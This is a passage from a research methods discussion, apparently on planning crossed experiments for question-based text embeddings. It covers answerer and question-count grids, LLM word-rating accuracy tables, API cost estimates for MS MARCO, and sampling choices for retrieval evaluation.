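A two-by-two grid is enough to calculate an interaction, but it can't show whether a slope is levelling off or whether one score is an outlier. In QA-Emb, the row for 518 questions changed the interpretation of the results. A sensible minimum is three answerers and three list sizes, each four times the last, such as 600, 2,400 and 9,600 questions. Each shorter list should be a random subset of the next longer one, as for a question-count curve, and all nine combinations should use the same texts.

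Each answerer's position on its axis has to be measured. *SCRIBE* shows a good way to do this, although it keeps the questions fixed. It has LLMs rate words from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as colour and pleasantness, and compares the results with existing human ratings of 535 words.

| Answerer | Correlation with human ratings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 2.16 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 1.70 |
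| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Average of all four | 0.77 | 1.07 |

The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA has a higher correlation than Qwen but also a larger error, which can happen if its ratings are consistently too high or too low. A regression can correct a constant offset, so correlation is the better measure when the ratings are used in a regression. Squared error may matter more when they are compared by cosine similarity, which doesn't correct the offset. The researchers could turn these ratings into a crossed experiment without new LLM calls by predicting brain activity from each answerer's ratings on random sets of 16, 32 and 65 properties.

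Sun and colleagues' estimates for MS MARCO, the search collection with 8.8 million articles, show how the cost of a grid grows with the number of questions:

| Number of questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $48,859 | $1,454,000 | $13 |
| 6,000 | $146,725 | $4,366,946 | $27 |
| 10,000 | $244,551 | $7,278,566 | $41 |

A grid with all three answerers would cost about $7.5 million, nearly all of it for GPT-4o, even though the shorter lists reuse the longest list's answers. Leaving out questions saves relatively little, since even 2,000 questions would cost about $1.5 million.

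Sampling texts saves far more. At the same prices per answer, answering all 10,000 questions for 1,500 sentence pairs (3,000 texts) costs about $83 with GPT-4o-mini and $2,500 with GPT-4o. Prices change quickly, but using 3,000 texts instead of 8.8 million cuts the cost by the same factor at any price.

The sample has to be large enough to measure the interaction. With 1,500 pairs, a similarity score near 78 has a standard error of about one point. If the errors in different cells of the grid have a correlation of 0.9, because every cell uses the same pairs, an order-averaged share has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The interaction has a standard error of about 0.6 points, twice as large, so measuring it as precisely as the shares takes four times as many pairs. A researcher without that many pairs should still be able to tell which change has the larger share.

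Retrieval needs more care because removing documents makes the task easier. Sun and colleagues scored MS MARCO on a 1% sample, and Benara and colleagues searched only 5,210 documents. In a small random sample, the right document has few close competitors, so a few broad questions may be enough to find it, and the question slope could look too flat. A better sample keeps the right document for each query and the wrong ones that ordinary search systems rank highest. Those wrong documents should come from several systems. If they all came from AnglE's rankings, the sample would contain the documents AnglE is most likely to rank too high, which would lower the reference score and make the gap look smaller than it is.
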